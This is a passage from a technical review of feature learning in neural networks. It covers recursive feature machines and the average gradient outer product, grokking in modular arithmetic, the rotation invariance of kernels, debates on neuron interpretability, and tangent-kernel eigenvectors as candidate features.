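A small example shows how the rounds build on each other. It uses the linear kernel xᵀMx' with no penalty, keeps only the diagonal of the AGOP, and sets s = 1/2. The machine has one training example, the input (2, 1) with label 2. The first fit is 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂. Its gradient is (0.8, 0.4) everywhere, so M becomes diag(0.8, 0.4), and the next fit is 0.89x₁ + 0.22x₂. The two fits after that are 0.94x₁ + 0.12x₂ and 0.97x₁ + 0.06x₂. The ratio of the x₁ coefficient to the x₂ coefficient doubles in every round, so the fit approaches x₁ alone.

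The machine thus turns a slight initial preference into a sparse rule. That rule may or may not be the true one, since 2x₂ fits the example equally well. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) analyses linear machines with a ridge penalty, noisy labels and several outputs. It reports similar convergence, with the distance to the optimum shrinking by a roughly constant factor per round after an initial period.

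With a nonlinear kernel, the first fit can guide the next round even though a fixed kernel in high dimension learns only the simplest part of the target. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) shows this for targets that depend on a few directions. With slightly more than d^p examples in d dimensions, the first fit captures mainly the part of the target that a polynomial of degree p can describe. Its error can remain large, but its AGOP still identifies all the relevant directions. Suppose the label is x₁ plus a cubic pattern in x₁. The linear part takes far fewer examples to fit than the cubic part and is enough to identify x₁, so the next round can learn the cubic part along that one direction.

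The simple part of the target must contain the relevant directions. The target x₁x₂ has no linear part, so the first fit can't learn anything useful until there are enough examples to fit quadratic patterns. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) treats it as a limitation that RFMs must fit a predictor before they can learn a feature. Its own method uses the labels to filter the current representation directly.

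### Results on tabular data

On the 121 tabular tasks, RFMs had the best average accuracy of the 182 methods in the comparison.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% |
| Same kernel (Laplace), fixed metric | 83.76% |
| Tangent kernel | 82.70% |
| Random forest | 81.96% |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 81.81% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

RFMs took 40 minutes for the whole set and the networks five hours on the same machine. The second row of the table separates the effect of the learned metric from that of the kernel. RFMs beat the random forest, the best of the 179 methods in an earlier survey, by 3.41 points. The Laplace kernel alone accounts for 1.80 of those points and the learned metric for 1.61. The networks did so badly here that beating them is little evidence of how networks learn features.

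On 12 CelebA classification tasks, the leading eigenvectors of the RFM's matrix and the trained network's first-layer Gram matrix had a correlation above 0.99. This is better evidence than the correlation within a single network, because the two matrices come from separately trained models.

An RFM uses one matrix M for the whole input space, a weakness the first section noted in Mahalanobis metrics generally. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting the data with a tree. It fits a quick RFM to a sample of the data, finds the leading eigenvector of its AGOP, and splits the data at the median along that direction. It repeats this within each group until each has at most a set number of examples, typically 60,000, then trains a separate RFM on each group.

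In one synthetic example, the label depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ when it is not. A single RFM identifies all seven coordinates as relevant. xRFM splits on x₀ first and then identifies the right three coordinates on each side. Because of this splitting, training time grows only slightly faster than the number of examples.

The team also gave the method the option of using only the diagonal of the AGOP. In a table each column usually has its own meaning, so a metric that weights columns separately may suit the data better than one that mixes them.

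On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 tabular datasets, xRFM was the most accurate of 32 methods on the 100 regression tasks and third on the 200 classification tasks. The other methods included gradient-boosted trees, the usual choice for such data, and TabPFN-v2, a pretrained transformer. On 17 larger datasets with 70,000 to 500,000 examples, xRFM ranked first in regression and second in classification. A learned metric is therefore useful in practice, regardless of what it reveals about networks.

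xRFM multiplies the inputs by the AGOP raised to the power 1/4 or 1/2. Squared distances involve that matrix twice, so the metric is the AGOP raised to the power 1/2 or 1, respectively.

### Edge detectors in images

For convolutional layers, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, averaged the gradient outer products over images and over the small patches that the filters act on. They compared this patch AGOP with the Gram matrix of the filters in each layer of well-known networks already trained on ImageNet. In AlexNet and one of the VGG networks, the correlation was above 0.9 in every layer, and it was lower before training. These networks are good test cases because other people had trained them for other purposes, with the usual complications such as batch normalisation and data augmentation.

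The team then replaced the network with a convolutional tangent kernel that had a learned patch metric, and trained it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The metric's leading eigenvectors looked like edge detectors, which respond where brightness changes sharply along some direction. The metric also picked out edges when applied to ImageNet photographs. First-layer filters in convolutional networks typically look like edge detectors too. So edge detectors can arise without training a network, although the kernel's architecture still supplied the division into patches.

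A single patch metric corresponds only to the first layer. One can extend the method to deeper layers by drawing random filters whose covariance is the learned metric, applying them and a nonlinearity to the images, and repeating the process on the output.

| Dataset | Fixed kernel | Learned metric, one layer | Learned metric, deep | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 81.38% | 85.02% | 87.28% | 84.48% |
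| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 91.76% | 93.02% | 93.02% | 93.35% |
| EMNIST (characters) | 86.01% | 86.73% | 87.60% | 88.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.74% | 67.97% | 67.97% | 64.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.64% | 37.64% | 37.64% | 29.78% |

The learned metric helps on SVHN, where many pictures contain distracting digits at the sides. It helped even more when the researchers hid MNIST digits at random places in images full of noise. It adds only a quarter of a point on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100. These two datasets have the most varied photographs, and CIFAR-10 is where large networks have their clearest lead over fixed kernels. The small network in this comparison, with three convolutional layers, does worse than the fixed kernel on both datasets, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method could close that lead. Computing time is one obstacle to finding out, since a strong convolutional kernel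 for CIFAR-10 can take 300 to 500 hours to compute on a graphics processor even without a learned metric.

The layer-by-layer construction also reproduces neural collapse, in which all examples of a class end up close to one point. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, alternated between multiplying the data by an AGOP matrix and applying random, untrained features. The AGOP step caused the classes to collapse. They also found that in trained networks, the part of the weights determined by WᵀW can account for most of the collapse.

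### Modular arithmetic

The most striking parallel between RFMs and networks comes from clock arithmetic. On a clock with 61 hours, 40 + 30 = 9, because 70 is 9 more than 61. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained models to add, subtract, multiply and divide in this way. The input is a list of 122 entries. A 1 among the first 61 marks the first number, a 1 among the last 61 marks the second, and all other entries are 0. The model has 61 outputs, one for each possible answer. It is trained on some of the number pairs and tested on the rest.

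Euclidean distance is a misleading measure of similarity for this task. The nearest neighbours of 40 + 30 are problems that share one of its numbers, such as 40 + 31, and these never have the same answer as 40 + 30. The problem 30 + 40 has the same answer, but it is as far from 40 + 30 as any input can be.

Neural networks trained on modular arithmetic often show a pattern called grokking. They soon fit the training pairs perfectly but get almost all other pairs wrong. Much later, their accuracy on the other pairs rises quickly to 100 per cent.

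RFMs do the same. Mallinar and colleagues used the quadratic kernel (xᵀMx')² and a Gaussian kernel, with s = 1/2 and no ridge penalty, so the machine fitted the training pairs exactly in every round. With the quadratic kernel, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly moved for about the first eight rounds. A few rounds later, test accuracy reached 100 per cent. The jump could not have been predicted from the training loss, which was zero throughout.

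The matrix M, however, changed steadily from the start. After training on addition or subtraction, the part of M that links the first number to the second had a striped pattern. Each entry depended only on the sum of the two numbers, or only on their difference, in modular arithmetic. Mallinar and colleagues call both patterns circulant for brevity. The distance from such a pattern fell almost linearly over the first ten rounds, including those when the test loss was flat.

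For multiplication and division, the stripes appear after one reorders the rows and columns. Every number from 1 to 60 is a power of 2 on this clock, and multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents. For example, 8 × 16 = 2³ × 2⁴ = 2⁷ = 128, which is 6 after two full turns. Ordering the rows and columns by exponent therefore makes multiplication look like addition.

Circulant matrices have a close connection with waves. For each whole number k, called a frequency, one can place the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/61. To add two numbers one adds their angles, and full turns drop out by themselves, as they do on the clock. Comparing the result with each candidate answer c at all 61 frequencies gives the score

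(1/61) Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/61),

which is 1 if c is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. These waves are the Fourier features of the task, and there is evidence from earlier studies that networks solve it in essentially this way. A circulant matrix only rescales and shifts such waves, so a kernel with a circulant metric can compare numbers by their waves.

Mallinar and colleagues proved that, for subtraction, a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices carries out exactly this algorithm. Their proof uses a separate matrix for each possible answer and assumes the training set contains every pair. It therefore does not explain how an RFM, which uses one matrix for all answers, solves pairs outside its training set, or why Fourier features arise.

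The team also trained networks with one hidden layer on half of all pairs. The correlation between the first layer's WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP was between 0.92 and 0.96 for the four operations, and both matrices had the striped pattern. Adding a penalty on the AGOP to the training loss made networks grok in cases where they otherwise did not, much as weight decay does. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that changing the training changed the outcome.

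The exact pattern of stripes does not matter much. When the researchers transformed the inputs with a random circulant matrix, an ordinary Gaussian kernel did better than an RFM that had to learn its own matrix. Networks trained on 17.5 per cent of the pairs also benefited, reaching full accuracy within several hundred epochs with the transformed inputs but still falling short after 3,000 with ordinary ones.

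So a slowly improving metric is enough to produce a sudden, late rise in accuracy, even without a neural network or gradient descent. But networks and RFMs behave differently on mathematical tasks with corrupted data, and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified RFM to close that gap.

### How much of the correlation would arise anyway?

The *Science* paper's title presents the AGOP as the mechanism of feature learning. Belkin is more cautious in UC San Diego's press release about the paper, *How do neural networks learn*, where he says the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks select what to attend to. In their 2026 survey of deep learning theory, Simon, Kunin and colleagues call the ansatz heuristic and inexact, and the theoretical explanations for it partial.

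One reason for caution is that the two matrices share an ingredient. By the chain rule, the AGOP for a layer with weights W is

A = WᵀCW,

where C is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to the layer's output Wh. The ansatz with s = 1 therefore compares WᵀW with WᵀCW. If C happens to be proportional to the identity, the match is perfect, whatever the network has learned.

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, measured how much the shared W contributes to the correlation. They trained a network on the sum x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁, using inputs that also had irrelevant coordinates. The correlation was 0.93. When they replaced C with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, it fell to 0.53. So the shared W produces a fair amount of the correlation by itself, and the rest comes from alignment between C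 and the weights.

The model a(w·x) from the previous section illustrates the problem. Its input gradient is aw, so its AGOP is a²wwᵀ, which is always proportional to the first layer's Gram matrix wwᵀ. The ansatz therefore holds exactly both at the start of training, when w points along the irrelevant coordinate, and at the end, when w points along the relevant one. Because the ansatz relates a network's weights only to the network's own sensitivities, it can hold even when both emphasize features that are irrelevant to the task.

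Tansley and colleagues found a similar effect in larger linear networks. With five linear layers followed by a ReLU layer, and with A raised to the power 1/5, the cosine similarity (like correlation, but without subtracting the means) between the two sides was already 0.915 before training. Training raised it to 1.000.

Their theorem explains the final value. In a linear network W_L⋯W₁ with L layers, the AGOP is the product W₁ᵀ⋯W_LᵀW_L⋯W₁. Call the layers balanced if W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_lW_lᵀ for each neighbouring pair. One can then replace the innermost factors step by step until only (W₁ᵀW₁)^L is left, so

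W₁ᵀW₁ = A^(1/L).

Gradient flow preserves balance, so a network that starts balanced satisfies this equation throughout training, for any data and labels. If the network starts unbalanced, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the imbalance in proportion to e^(−2λt). For linear networks, then, the rule follows from balanced initial weights or from weight decay rather than from the labels, though the labels do determine what both matrices converge to.

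The correct power also depends on depth, and correlation is a poor way to find it. Suppose a balanced linear network with four layers multiplies one input direction by 4 and another by 1. Its AGOP is diag(16, 1) and its first-layer Gram matrix is diag(2, 1). With s = 1, the ansatz overstates the relative importance of the first direction by a factor of eight, yet the cosine similarity of the two matrices is 0.92.

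In nonlinear networks the rule can fail for every power. Tansley and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the sum of the positive parts of x₁ and x₂, with one ReLU unit for each coordinate. Its weight matrix is the identity, and so is its Gram matrix. If all combinations of signs are equally common, the AGOP is

A = ¼ (2 1; 1 2),

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its off-diagonal entries come from inputs at which both units are active. The eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, and no positive power makes them equal, as the identity would require. Again the cosine similarity is high, at 0.89. Adding a third hidden unit with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero turns the Gram matrix into (2 1; 1 2), so the ansatz now holds exactly, although the new unit does nothing. Weight decay would remove such a unit.

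What gradient descent itself contributes is clearest early in training. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala subtracted the initial weights and followed the change ΔW. After a short time t, the two matrices to compare are approximately

ΔWᵀΔW ≈ t² XᵀDPDX and ΔWᵀCΔW ≈ t² XᵀDP²DX.

Here X holds the layer's inputs, D holds the loss derivatives of the examples, and P is the Gram matrix of the gradients with respect to the layer's output. The two sides differ only in that P is squared on the right. A matrix and its square have the same eigenvectors, so the two sides are often similar. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and a very wide network with one hidden layer, the researchers proved that the correlation between these leading terms tends to 1.

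The correlation between the ansatz's two expressions is not always high. Researchers constructed datasets that make the expressions differ, and their theory correctly predicted the lower correlations. Large initial weights also weaken the correlation, because the initial part of WᵀW, which resembles the identity matrix, hides what training has added. With large initial weights, the network's features were also worse. When the researchers made the first layer move at a fixed, high speed regardless of the gradient's size, both the correlation and the features improved. The ansatz therefore reflects something about feature learning, since it tends to hold best when the weights have moved far from their initial values.

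### A rival rule from weight decay

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a different formula for WᵀW. Belkin, a co-author of the original ansatz, is also a co-author here. The derivation starts from the same condition as the after-training kernel result in the previous section: the gradient is zero once training with weight decay of strength λ comes to rest. For one layer and an average loss over n examples, this means

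λW = −(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢhᵢᵀ,

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and uᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying by Wᵀ from the left turns uᵢ into gᵢ, the gradient with respect to the layer's input, and gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ.

The result is exact and applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, but it doesn't determine which solution training will reach. In networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the right-hand side generally correlated more highly with WᵀW than the AGOP did.

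Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a task on which the two rules disagree. The label is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0), and one in 100,000 has coordinates drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. At the common input the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), and because the AGOP is an average over the data, x₁ and x₂ dominate it. But the network needs large weights on x₃ and x₄ to fit the rare inputs. After training, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for the new rule and below 0.068 for the AGOP.

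This dataset is deliberately extreme. The authors also show why the two rules usually agree. For kernels that depend only on the inner product xᵀMx', they write both matrices as sums over pairs of training examples. The sums differ only in a factor that measures how similar the two examples are. In modular addition, the two versions of this factor were almost exactly proportional.

The new rule is seriously limited as an account of learning. On CIFAR-10, its correlation with WᵀW was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. The rule also requires weight decay. Its right-hand side contains the activations and gradients of the finished network, so it cannot predict the features before training. The ansatz has this last problem too, because its AGOP is that of the trained network.

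An RFM avoids that circularity by computing features from the data alone, but its success is not strong evidence that the AGOP is the true mechanism, because another formula works about as well. Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP in step 3 of the algorithm with their own formula. On 120 of the tabular tasks, average accuracy was 85.22 per cent with the new formula, 85.10 with the AGOP and 83.71 with a fixed metric. On modular addition, the RFM fitted the training pairs before reaching 100 per cent on the test pairs with either formula, but the two formulas produced different circulant matrices from the same training pairs.

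## What inside a network does a kernel leave undetermined?

Multiplying a weight matrix W on the left by a rotation R changes what every hidden unit computes but leaves WᵀW unchanged, because (RW)ᵀRW = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW. So even a perfect formula for WᵀW, which the previous section looked for, would not determine what any single unit responds to, and neither would a kernel.

### Rotating the features

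Take any feature map φ and any matrix R with RᵀR = I, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Then

⟨Rφ(x), Rφ(x')⟩ = φ(x)ᵀRᵀRφ(x') = ⟨φ(x), φ(x')⟩,

so φ and Rφ have the same kernel. The converse also holds. If two feature maps have the same number of entries and the same kernel on every pair of inputs, some such R turns one into the other. A representation kernel therefore determines a layer's activations up to a rotation and no further. In a layer of 640 numbers, the width of a small language model that comes up below, a rotation has 640 × 639/2 = 204,480 free angles.

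The effect appears with only two neurons. If h₁ responds to dogs and h₂ to cars, we can compare them with their normalised sum and difference, s = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and d = (h₁ − h₂)/√2.

| Image | h₁, h₂ | s, d |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Car | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Dog in a car | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The similarity between the dog and the dog in a car is 1 in both columns, and the other similarities also match. But the first pair of neurons is easy to label, while in the second pair, s responds to both dogs and cars, and d is positive for one and negative for the other. The kernel alone is not enough to tell which pair it came from.

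The kernel also does not determine the number of neurons, as the three-entry and four-entry feature maps in the first section showed, or how later layers use the activations. Two networks can have the same hidden-layer kernel even if one is a dog detector because its output layer passes on h₁ and the other is a car detector because its output layer passes on h₂.

Whether one can rotate a network in this way without changing its outputs depends on the layer. If the next operation is a linear map W, replacing W by WRᵀ undoes the rotation, because WRᵀRφ = Wφ. In a transformer, each block reads from and adds to a running vector, the residual stream, through linear maps. Apart from details of normalisation, one can rotate the whole stream, adjust these maps, and get the same outputs.

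Hidden neurons inside a block are different, because the architecture applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately, which gives information that the kernel doesn't. A ReLU can't output −0.71, which is d's value for the car. Knowing that activations are never negative can also remove the ambiguity. The feature vectors of the dog and the car are perpendicular, and two perpendicular vectors in a plane must lie along the axes if neither has negative entries. So in this example the kernel and the ReLU together identify both neurons, up to their order. This stops working when there are many more neurons than properties.

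The optimiser can also favour some coordinates over others. A network and its rotated copy remain rotated copies of each other when trained with plain gradient descent, but not when trained with Adam, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately. Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Chris Olah reported in 2023 that a few coordinates of the residual stream in trained transformers take unusually large values, and argued that Adam was probably the cause.

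### What the tangent kernel adds

The tangent kernel depends on the weights as well as the activations, so it contains more information. Take one weight matrix W with input h(x), and let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the product Wh(x). The gradient with respect to W itself is then the outer product of g(x) and h(x), and W contributes

(g(x)·g(x')) (h(x)·h(x'))

to the tangent kernel. This is the finite-network counterpart of the formula by Bordelon and Pehlevan. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, derives the corresponding expressions for the layers of a transformer.

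The second factor is the representation kernel of the layer's input. The first depends on how the later layers use the layer's result, and it can distinguish the dog detector from the car detector. Suppose both neurons are ReLUs and the two images being compared are the dog and the dog in a car. If the network's output is the dog detector h₁, that neuron is active for both images, so the gradient factor for the layer's incoming weights is 1. If the output is the car detector h₂, that neuron is inactive for the dog alone, so the factor is 0.

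Even so, both factors are inner products, so rotating h or g changes neither. Rotating the full list of weights also leaves the whole tangent kernel unchanged. From the kernel, we can tell that the later layers use some combination of the hidden neurons, but not which ones.

The result from Courtois and colleagues implies that the extra information disappears for a linear last layer. In a transformer this layer is the unembedding, which turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next word. Its part of the tangent kernel for any one word is therefore just the representation kernel of the final residual stream.

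### Do individual neurons matter?

Losing track of single neurons would matter little if they were arbitrary mixtures of features, as Christian Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013. They looked for the images that most activated a given neuron and those that most activated a random direction in the same layer. The images for a random direction seemed to share a theme about as often as the images for a neuron.

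David Bau and colleagues ran a stricter test in 2017. They measured how much the image regions where a neuron was active overlapped with regions people had labelled with concepts, such as objects and textures. After they randomly rotated the layer, far fewer concepts had a matching unit. The rotation changes neither the kernel nor what a linear classifier can do with the layer, so no analysis of the representation kernel could have recovered the match between neurons and concepts in those image networks.

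Language models looked less orderly, because many of their neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction, only roughly perpendicular to the others. For example, a network with two neurons can place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. When only the first feature is present, the value along its own direction is 1 and the value along each of the other two is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. So the two neurons can carry three features without error as long as only one is present at a time. When two are present together, the value along each of their directions drops to 0.5.

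If features are stored like this, researchers need to look for a long list of directions. They usually do so with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. But Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, now argues that much of this was a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay offered as a working hypothesis, Cammarata re-examines the cases that had persuaded the field. One was InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer contained almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. According to the essay, ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also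 trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the neurons combining unrelated things that superposition predicts.

In another case, Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in 2019 in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

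For language models, the essay gives rough figures from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. About 90 per cent of these have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A second job that looks unrelated is often an outgrowth of the first. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

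These figures differ greatly from earlier ones. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Also in 2023, an OpenAI project started by Cammarata counted about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. But the studies used different models (Anthropic's had a single layer), tools and criteria, so the gap does not measure progress on a single scale. Cammarata also concedes that the share of neurons with one function depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single function.

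Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more systematic evidence from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

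Automated research agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Given the description, a second model could judge with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. That test is fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, most of which is unrelated to any particular neuron. Predicting strong activations word by word is harder. Replacing the real activations with the predicted ones repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. The descriptions could also be used to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a ten-billion-token corpus.

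Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their claims are mostly about strong activations. A defender of superposition could reply that overlapping features would show up in the weak activations, and that 2.9 per cent of the loss is not negligible. Still, a description that predicts a neuron's effects on the rest of the model is much better evidence than a theme someone notices in the examples that activate it most.

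A kernel cannot recover the missing information, whichever side of this dispute is right. If most neurons are interpretable as they stand, the kernel discards the coordinates in which the network is easiest to read. If features are in superposition, they are directions in activation space, and a rotation that leaves the kernel unchanged moves those too. The kernel does preserve how properties vary from one input to another.

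### Eigenvectors as candidate features

An eigenvector of a Gram matrix assigns one number to each input, without reference to neurons. Lin conjectured that the leading eigenvectors of the empirical tangent kernel correspond to features of a trained network, and tested this in cases where the features were already known. The rotation argument does not rule this out, because a feature that is present in only some inputs is also a pattern over inputs.

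A kernel's eigenvectors also may not match the properties a network detects, because eigenvectors are perpendicular and ordered by size, and the properties need not be either. Suppose that h₁, the dog pattern, and h₂, the car pattern, have equal variance over a set of photographs and a correlation of 0.2, because some of the photographs show dogs in cars. The leading eigenvectors of the centred representation kernel are then the sum and difference of h₁ and h₂, with variances in the ratio 1.2 to 0.8. If the correlation is zero, the two eigenvalues are equal, and every mixture of h₁ and h₂ is an eigenvector.

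Lin's first test used addition modulo 29, the clock arithmetic of the previous section. The network had one hidden layer of 512 units that square their inputs, and it grokked between about epochs 75 and 100. Its tangent kernel for a single output had two groups of 56 leading eigenvectors, with a sharp drop in the eigenvalues after each group. The first group matched the waves in the two input numbers, a and b, and the second matched the waves in a + b and a − b.

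| Eigenvectors | Waves in a | Waves in a + b | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| Second group | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

A score of 28 would be a perfect match. The 14 frequencies on this clock each have a sine and a cosine, which makes 28 waves in a. These waves span all the functions of a that average to zero, because those functions also form a space of 28 dimensions. Any other complete set of such functions would have scored the same, so the first group shows only that the kernel has patterns that depend on a alone or on b alone.

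The first group also existed before training. In the input encoding from the previous section, two problems have an inner product of zero unless they share a number, and this inner product is a factor in the first layer's part of the kernel. Lin shows that this factor, together with the symmetry of the clock, produces the first group when the weights are random.

The second group did develop during training. The overlap with the waves in a + b was small at first and rose smoothly, fastest around the onset of grokking. Since the correct answer is a function of a + b, some of this is the alignment with the labels that Atanasov and others had already measured. The waves in a − b are more informative, because the labels do not depend on a − b. They arise inside the network when a hidden unit squares the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, since

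cos A · cos B = ½ cos(A + B) + ½ cos(A − B).

The output layer then combines the units so that the difference waves cancel. Both kinds of wave appear in the same group of eigenvectors, but only one kind contributes to the answer. Here the kernel correctly shows what the hidden layer computes, but not which part of it the network later uses.

A one-layer transformer gave a sharper test, because such models use only a few frequencies, which depend on the random seed. In the run Lin analysed, the key frequencies were 1 and 12. Lin computed a separate kernel for each weight matrix, since the largest would otherwise have dominated the rest. In the attention layer and both matrices of the block's hidden layer, the five leading eigenvectors matched waves in a and b at the two key frequencies, with scores between 3.86 and 3.90 out of 4. At the unembedding, they matched waves in a + b with a score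 of 3.97. Random vectors scored no more than 0.16. A general preference for functions of a + b could not have picked out two frequencies from 14. But the kernel at the unembedding is the plain representation kernel, so ordinary inner products of activations would have been enough for that result.

The third model, Gemma-3-270M, is a small pretrained language model from Google with 18 layers. Lin chose 1,024 passages of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, so that eight parts of speech were equally common among the next words. At each layer, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of a tangent kernel and, as a baseline, the top 25 principal components of the activations. For each of 14 grammatical properties of the word the model predicted next, Lin used half of the passages to choose the best candidate from each method and the other half to score it by the area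 under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Property of the predicted word | Tangent kernel | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive | 0.9995 | 0.983 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |

The tangent kernel did better than principal components on 13 of the 14 properties, all but third person, with an average lead of about 0.03. Principal components are the eigenvectors of the centred representation kernel, so this test compares two kernels. One would expect the tangent kernel to do well, because all 14 properties concern the predicted word. Gradients of the output measure what affects that prediction, while activations also contain much that does not. A fairer comparison would include properties of the passage that have no bearing on the next word.

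Some eigenvectors were also recognisable without labels. The passages that scored highest on one of them nearly all broke off before an infinitive, often after "started to" or "wanted to". Lin acknowledges that the experiment used one small model and very simple text, and that it found correlations without testing whether intervening on these directions changes what the model does.

In *Progress Report*, a post of 25 November, Lin (2026) announced that the project was deprioritising the method. The post describes an attempt to explain the modular-arithmetic results with mean-field theory, the kind of self-consistent calculation that Bordelon and Pehlevan used for wide networks. Lin's team wanted to know whether two observations hold more widely: that a gap opens in the kernel's eigenvalues once the network has learned the sum waves, and that the eigenvectors rotate towards the features during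 learning. They worked through an earlier analysis of a network at equilibrium under noisy training, and did a new analysis of how a network changes as it trains.

The model a(w·x) from earlier sections gives a reason to doubt that the gap is a general sign of a learned feature. Both a = 1, w = (1, 0) and a = 10, w = (0.1, 0) compute x₁ exactly. The matrix in the tangent kernel has eigenvalues 2 and 1 in the first setting, but 100.01 and 100 in the second, where the gap is hardly noticeable. *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* (Mainali, 2026) explains a case in which learning adds a separate term to the covariance of the hidden weights along the useful direction, so a gap can be a real sign of a learned feature, but its absence may only mean that the weights started out large.

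The match with known features in modular arithmetic holds for those networks, and the grammar experiment is an encouraging result in a small model. Together they are still well short of a general method for finding features, which is consistent with Lin's decision to give the approach a lower priority.

### One function, different networks

The two settings of a and w also respond differently to new training, though no test of inputs and outputs before retraining could have revealed this. If the target changes, the second model's output at first moves about 50 times as fast as the first's for the same error, because its tangent kernel is about 50 times larger.

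Barak (2026), in *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs*, extends the same idea to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In networks whose connections have a simple, low-rank structure, a few summary numbers describe both activity and learning. Some of these numbers fully determine the activity, output and loss. Others affect none of these but are needed to predict how the network will learn next. Further training can therefore reveal differences between networks that had been functionally equivalent. In some conditions, the numbers that don't affect the output can also retain information about how the network was trained.

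The product a·w does not determine the value of a² − w², which gradient flow conserves. The tangent kernel depends on that value, so it gives more information than the function does. The kernel also depends on many details that a user of the network would never notice.

Representation kernels can also change while the network's function stays the same. Multiplying one ReLU neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but it can change which training examples are nearest to a query in the hidden layer. Suppose a query has activations (1, 0) and two training examples have (0.8, 0) and (1, 0.5). The first example is nearer, at a distance of 0.2 against 0.5. After the first neuron's activation is multiplied by 10, the distances are 2 and 0.5, so the second example is nearer.

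Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe worked out in 2025 how far this freedom goes in two-layer linear networks, and checked their results in simulations of nonlinear ones. They found that having similar representations did not imply that two networks computed the same function, or vice versa. Robustness to noise in the weights tied the representation to the task, but low test error and robustness to noise in the inputs did not. The scaled neuron shows why weight noise matters, since an error of a given size in its outgoing weight changes the output ten times as much as it did before the scaling. Computing the right function therefore doesn't require an orderly representation, though there may be other good reasons for trained networks to end up with one.

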